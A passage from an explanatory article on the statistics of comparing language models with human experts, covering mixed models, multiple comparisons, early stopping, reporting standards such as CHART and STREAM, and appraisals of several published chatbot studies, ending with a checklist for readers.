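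The modern solution is a mixed model, which gives each question and each grader its own effect, estimates how much the effects vary across questions and across graders, and includes both kinds of variation in the standard error. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny show how to do this when every participant sees the same items, and how large the bias can be when researchers ignore either source of variation.

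Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, applied the idea to brain scans. In simulations with 64 people and 16 items (images or words), allowing for the choice of items reduced the standardised effect by an average of 67% when the items varied moderately. With 16 people and 64 items, the reduction was 17%. Studies with many graders and few questions risk overstating effects in the same way. Westfall and colleagues suggest using more items or showing different people different items.

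For right-or-wrong answers, the equivalent is a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the answerer's ability plus the easiness of the question. This is the main method in the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), which applies it to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models usually gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Mixed models require more assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, although researchers can check some of these against the data.

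A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. Accuracy varied more between questions on word problems about tables of data, while models answered the same question less consistently on problems about logical validity. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the logic problems, and extra questions would help more on the table problems.

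The hospital could fit such a model to its 40 questions, but three specialists are too few to estimate how much specialists vary. A mixed model also can't correct for badly chosen questions. The research methods blog Data Colada objects that earlier papers on this problem call for many stimuli but say little about how to choose them, and implicitly treat any set as a representative sample.

### Small subgroups

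Dividing a set of 50 questions by topic soon leaves groups too small to show where a model is strong or weak. *TheoPhysEval* has 11 themes with between two and seven problems each. The Wilson interval would be 34% to 100% for an agent that solved both particle physics problems, and 65% to 100% for one that solved all seven quantum field theory problems.

Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a test of translation into two Namibian languages, with about nine held-back sentences for each of 11 language features, such as negation. Küpers calls this "a working minimum" for comparing systems on a single feature. Nine sentences would be very few if each were scored right or wrong, because a significant result would require one system to get at least six sentences right that the other got wrong, a gap of at least 67 percentage points. Translation scores are continuous and carry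 more information, and Küpers doesn't intend the scores for single features as headline results.

Li and colleagues divided their 25 questions into five topics and concluded that all the models were weaker on treatment. DeepSeek had 8 good responses out of 10 on that topic, counting English and Chinese separately. But both failures were on the same question, about the standard treatment for the disease. DeepSeek therefore failed only one question out of 25, and a single failure had a one in five chance of falling under treatment at random. This failure is weak evidence about treatment questions in general, though it is still worrying because patients are likely to ask that question.

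To claim that a model is worse on one topic, a researcher should test the difference between that topic and the rest. The model may trail the experts significantly on one topic and not on another only because the second topic has fewer questions.

### Many comparisons

If a researcher tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

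Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five agents make ten pairs, so each p-value would have to be below 0.005. To reach that, one agent has to win at least nine splits to none, rather than six. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

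Astra's splits against the other four agents are 28–0, 22–0, 15–0 and 3–0, and the respective thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first three comparisons pass easily, but the fourth, with Opus, fails, as it did without a correction.

Even very large tests can fail to separate models that are next to each other in a ranking. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which uses those comparisons, might have found more of these gaps to be significant.

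The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. Someone who tries six ways of grading and reports only the best one has made six comparisons.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the result during a study and stopping when it becomes significant is another way of running many tests. Suppose experts have no real preference between two models, and the researcher tests the result after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 comparisons. With the thresholds in the preferences table, a single test after 50 comparisons would find a false winner about 3% of the time. Stopping at the first significant result raises this to about 10%.

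The researcher should therefore fix the number of questions in advance. If experts' time is expensive enough to make stopping early worthwhile, the plan can allow a set number of checks, with a stricter threshold at each. With five checks, requiring a p-value below 0.01 every time keeps the overall risk of a false positive below 5%. Adding questions because the first 40 gave a p-value of 0.08 also raises this risk, unless the original plan allowed for it.

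### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose experts prefer one model's answers 55% of the time. In a study of 50 comparisons without ties, that model needs at least 33 wins, or 66%, for a significant result. It will get that many only about 8% of the time. When it does, its measured win rate will average 68%, which is 18 points above an even split, while its true win rate is only five points above. About 3% of the significant results will favor the other model.

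The measured rates from all such studies would average 55%, so the exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant ones. Readers often see only those, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish them. Significant results from larger studies are less exaggerated, because smaller differences can reach significance. With 785 comparisons, the number needed for 80% power in this example, a win rate of about 54% is significant.

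The problem is worst when the true difference is small compared with what the study can detect. Selection could explain little of Astra's lead over Gemini because the lead is so large. But if a study of 40 questions finds that a model beats specialists by 20 points, with a p-value of 0.04, the true lead is probably smaller than 20 points.

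## Reporting a study and judging a published one

Readers can't judge a model's 20-point lead over specialists unless the researchers report how they chose the questions, who graded the answers and how many comparisons they made. Many papers leave out some of these details, and others include them but have serious weaknesses.

### How common the faults are

Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 31 infectious-disease studies and found that 11 (35%) had fewer than 50 cases, which they judged too few. They found no blinding in 24 studies (77%). Twelve (39%) had no expert comparison and compared models only with each other or with guideline text. However, the review elsewhere lists specialists as the comparator in only eight of the 31 studies, so the share without an expert comparison may be well above 39%. Most studies asked each question only once.

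These counts are only a rough guide to quality, because a small question set can be enough to detect a very large difference, and blinding matters little when marking follows a fixed key.

Gorenshtein and colleagues rated the risk of bias separately, using QUADAS-AI, a tool for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. Its four parts cover how a study selected its cases, how it ran the AI system, how it established the right answers, and whether every case went through the same process. Only seven of the 31 studies had a low overall risk. The reviewers rated the reference standard as low risk in 27 studies, but they criticised 14 studies for judging answers by their agreement with a guideline without considering the clinical context.

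A different tool can produce very different risk-of-bias ratings. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 168 medical studies and rated none as having a high risk of bias. It used the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a general tool for observational studies that predates language models. The two reviews covered different studies, but the choice of tool probably explains much of the difference in ratings. The 34 studies of open-ended questions in the larger review had about 60 questions each on average, which gives an interval of about 13 points either side of a 50% score.

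Similar problems occur outside medicine. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged long texts written by models. They checked whether each paper reported 20 details:

- four about the task, such as which qualities the judges rated and what instructions they received;
- nine about the judging, such as the number of texts and judges, recruitment and pay;
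- seven about the analysis, such as agreement between judges, statistical measures and limitations.

Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of these. The median was 7, although even a brief mention of a detail counted. Most papers gave the number of texts (85%) and the number of judges (77%), but only 9% reported statistical measures, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. Among papers with more than one judge, about half reported how often the judges agreed.

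The median sample was 170 items, so a typical study wasn't tiny. If the items were independent, the interval around a 50% score would extend about 7.5 points either side. But readers often don't have enough information to tell whether the items were independent or the judges reliable. Some researchers may have done careful checks without reporting them, as with the missing time limits in the *HumanVQA* audit.

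Even careful researchers can report details inconsistently. Mei and colleagues report their own agreement on yes-or-no items as 81%, with a kappa of 0.51. But in a sample paragraph showing other researchers how to report such a study, they give these figures as 73% and 0.54.

### What the reporting standards require

A reporting standard lists the details that a paper should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn no, half or full credit for each.

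To fully meet the standard, a report has to give the number of questions and, if they came from a longer test, how the researchers selected them. It also has to identify who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. If people graded the answers, it has to give the number of graders, their qualifications, whether they were blinded, and a measure of how well they agreed. It has to include a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty for the scores, and how many times the researchers ran the test on the model.

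Under the criteria for human baselines, a report has to give the number of participants, their exact fields of expertise, how the researchers recruited them, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. It also has to disclose any important difference between the people's test and the model's, for example if each expert answered only questions in their own field. A report without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

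The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. It sets no minimum number of questions. A report could apparently get full credit for its answer key by disclosing that nobody had checked it. This is deliberate, so that readers can see the flaws for themselves.

One of the standard's examples could mislead, though. It gives an invented score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The variation between runs alone would produce an interval of that width (2 × 8.2/√10 ≈ 5.2 points either side). A researcher who copied the example would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is often larger than the uncertainty from repeated runs.

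Medical researchers have a separate standard, CHART, for studies of health advice from chatbots. The CHART Collaborative developed it through a survey of 531 people and three meetings of a 48-member panel (*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, 2025). Its checklist has 12 items divided into 39 subitems. They include the exact model version, the date of each query, the full prompts and answers, the reference standard, whether the graders were blinded, and any harmful answers.

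The checklist only requires researchers to explain how they chose the sample size. The companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), recommends calculating it statistically in advance "if possible". The article defines the sample as the number of independent responses, but doesn't mention that several chatbots' answers to the same question aren't independent.

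*Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* followed CHART and included a completed checklist. It treated 100 responses as its units of analysis, although they came from putting the same 20 questions to five chatbots.

CHART also sets few requirements for reference answers. The companion article recommends taking them from guidelines based on a systematic review of the evidence, but it also accepts textbooks, websites and the investigators' own opinions. Researchers must define the reference standard, but CHART doesn't require them to have a second expert check it or to estimate how many reference answers are wrong. The CHART Collaborative notes that its checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality, and that no such tool exists for studies of this kind.

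A third standard, TRIPOD-LLM, extends an older standard for medical prediction models to cover language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to studies in the hospital's field, kidney disease. Most of the studies explained their background and aims adequately, but they often omitted details of the data and prompts and seldom reported sharing their code. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* sets a better example by including a completed checklist that shows where each item appears in the paper.

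Many researchers use none of these standards. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of chatbots that hold longer conversations, only one of eight studies cited a reporting guideline for language models.

The hospital should follow CHART and also publish a table with one row for each of its 40 questions. Each row would contain the question (without identifying patient details), the original and corrected reference answers, and every answer with its marks. Readers could then count the independent questions, redo the paired test and see how much the result depends on any reference answer they doubt. The paper should also give the non-inferiority margin and the date the researcher set it.

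### Appraising a study of bone stress injuries

Bone stress injuries are damage from repeated loading. They are common among runners and range from mild reactions to fractures. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026) reports how ChatGPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot answered questions about these injuries in October 2025. The researchers concluded that the chatbots performed moderately to very well, had different strengths, and could support but not replace expert judgment.

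No specialist answered the questions, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is as good as a specialist. Gandini and colleagues make claims only about how experts rated the chatbots' answers and how the chatbots compared with each other.

**The questions came from a published consensus.** An international panel had used the Delphi method to agree on statements about these injuries. Gandini and colleagues chose ten questions to cover the main topics, from diagnosis to return to sport. They published the panel's agreement on the underlying statements, which ranged from about 79% to 100%. The questions covered the subject well for such a small set, but they weren't a random sample of what doctors ask, and they left out the most disputed issues. The consensus was also freely available online, and some chatbots cited it, so the study is weaker evidence about questions whose answers a chatbot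 can't look up.

The paper doesn't mention reference answers for the graders. The questions came from the consensus, but the experts seem to have rated accuracy from their own knowledge. That is reasonable for advice with many acceptable forms, but a mistake the experts shared would have gone unnoticed.

**The grading was careful.** Five experts from several specialties, each with at least 15 years' experience, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without being told which chatbot had written it. The researchers removed introductory phrases and lists of sources that might have identified a chatbot, but acknowledge that its style could still have given it away. Perplexity consistently gave well-organised sources, so its ratings for trust might have been higher if the experts had seen them.

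Gandini and colleagues also report the experts' agreement on each quality separately. Measured with Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings, agreement was 0.84 for accuracy but only 0.29 for harm, a difference that an overall figure would have hidden. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the ratings were 4 or 5, which makes close agreement easy.

The researchers suggest that experts disagreed about harm because it depends on context and clinical judgment. The scale, which ran from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent") for every quality, may also have contributed. Unless the experts had further instructions, some may have used a 5 for harm to mean that an answer was very safe, and others that it was very harmful.

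**The p-values understate the uncertainty.** Each chatbot's ten answers received 50 ratings in total. The researchers compared the chatbots with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. According to the abstract, they first calculated a median for each question and chatbot. That would leave 50 values, ten per chatbot, and the test statistic could not exceed 49. It would approach 49 only if each chatbot's scores varied very little. The statistic for clarity was 42, but the published ratings varied far too much for 50 medians to produce such a high value. The test therefore probably treated all 250 ratings as independent.

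If the correlation between experts' ratings of the same answer is 0.5, each chatbot's 50 ratings carry as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent ones, and the test statistics shrink to about a third of their size. The differences in clarity and comprehensiveness would still be significant, with p-values just below 0.01, but those in reasoning and trust would not, with p-values of about 0.13 and 0.10. This correction is rough, since the study doesn't report the correlation. A paired test could also be more sensitive because all the chatbots answered the same questions.

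Gandini and colleagues take the non-significant results for accuracy (p = 0.058) and harm (p = 0.49) as a sign that the chatbots had a similar baseline of correctness and safety. Ten questions are far too few to show that. Even if a chatbot had answered all ten safely, its true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 26%.

**The repeatability test was a good idea but used too few questions.** Three people each asked every chatbot nine other questions, using separate devices and new accounts or private browser windows. Two reviewers then scored the consistency of the three answers from 1 to 3. ChatGPT averaged 2.56, Perplexity and Gemini 2.22, Claude 2.17 and Copilot 1.89.

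ChatGPT scored three points more than Perplexity in total. If it scored one point higher on three questions and the same on the other six, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.25. Its lead over Copilot is six points. If that came from one point on each of six questions, the p-value would be 0.03, which isn't significant after correcting for ten pairs of chatbots. Gandini and colleagues didn't test these differences, but they describe ChatGPT as the most reproducible. The repeats also don't show how much the ratings of the ten main questions would have changed if the researchers had asked those questions again.

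The study still supports a few conclusions. The experts gave most of the answers good ratings. They probably found Claude's answers less clear than the others', and Copilot's less complete than ChatGPT's or Claude's. These findings apply to ten questions and to chatbot versions that are now more than a year old. Gandini and colleagues warn that a different ten questions could have produced different comparisons. The study doesn't establish that the chatbots were equally accurate or equally safe, and its rankings for trust and repeatability are weak evidence.

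### A modest claim from 22 reviews

A weaker design can still support a modest claim. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) describes a system for studies that ask people about their mood and activities several times a day. The system chooses which questions to ask next and when. One expert compared 22 pairs of outputs from this system and an unmodified language model, and preferred the new system in 15 pairs and the unmodified model in five, with two ties.

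Excluding ties, the new system won 15 of 20 comparisons (75%, with a Wilson interval of 53% to 89%). That is just enough for statistical significance, and a less careful researcher might have reported that experts prefer the new system.

Ahmadi and colleagues instead report that "one involved domain expert" preferred it. They disclose that this expert was a coauthor who knew the study's aims and helped decide what the reviews would measure. They don't claim that the reviews were blinded, because the surviving records don't show that the expert was unaware of which system was which. They add that the 22 cases came from only eight people's records and that they had no rule for when to stop collecting reviews. The interval doesn't account for any of these possible biases, so they treat the result as early feedback for development, not validation.

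They also publish less favorable results. The system combines a simple statistical model, which proposes the questions and timing, with a language model that makes the final choice and explains it. On their measure of how useful the chosen questions were, the statistical model alone scored 0.852 and the full system scored 0.832. A stricter reviewer would probably still accept their conclusion, because they claim little more than that one colleague liked the outputs.

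### A checklist for readers

A study doesn't have to pass every check below to be useful, but a failure should limit what the reader concludes from it.

| What to check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Did experts answer the same questions, or only grade the model's answers? | A claim of expert-level performance without an expert baseline |
| How did the researchers choose the questions, and did they drop any after seeing the answers? | A set that favours the model or the experts |
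| Could the model have seen the answers in training or looked them up? | A score that partly reflects memory or search |
| Who checked the reference answers, and did they also review answers marked right? | Wrong references, or corrections that can only raise the score |
| Who were the experts, how long did they have, and what could they consult? | A baseline that is too easy or too hard to beat |
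| Did the graders know who wrote each answer, or have a stake in the result? | Biased grading |
| How often did the graders agree on each quality they rated? | Conclusions based on unreliable ratings, as with harm in the bone stress study |
| Does the sample size count questions, or repeated answers and ratings? | Intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small |
| If the study found no significant difference, how large a difference could it have missed? | A small study presented as proof of equality |
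| How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which one did they plan as the main one? | A chance result presented as a discovery |
| Would the conclusion change if two or three marks were wrong? | A result that depends on a few doubtful reference answers |
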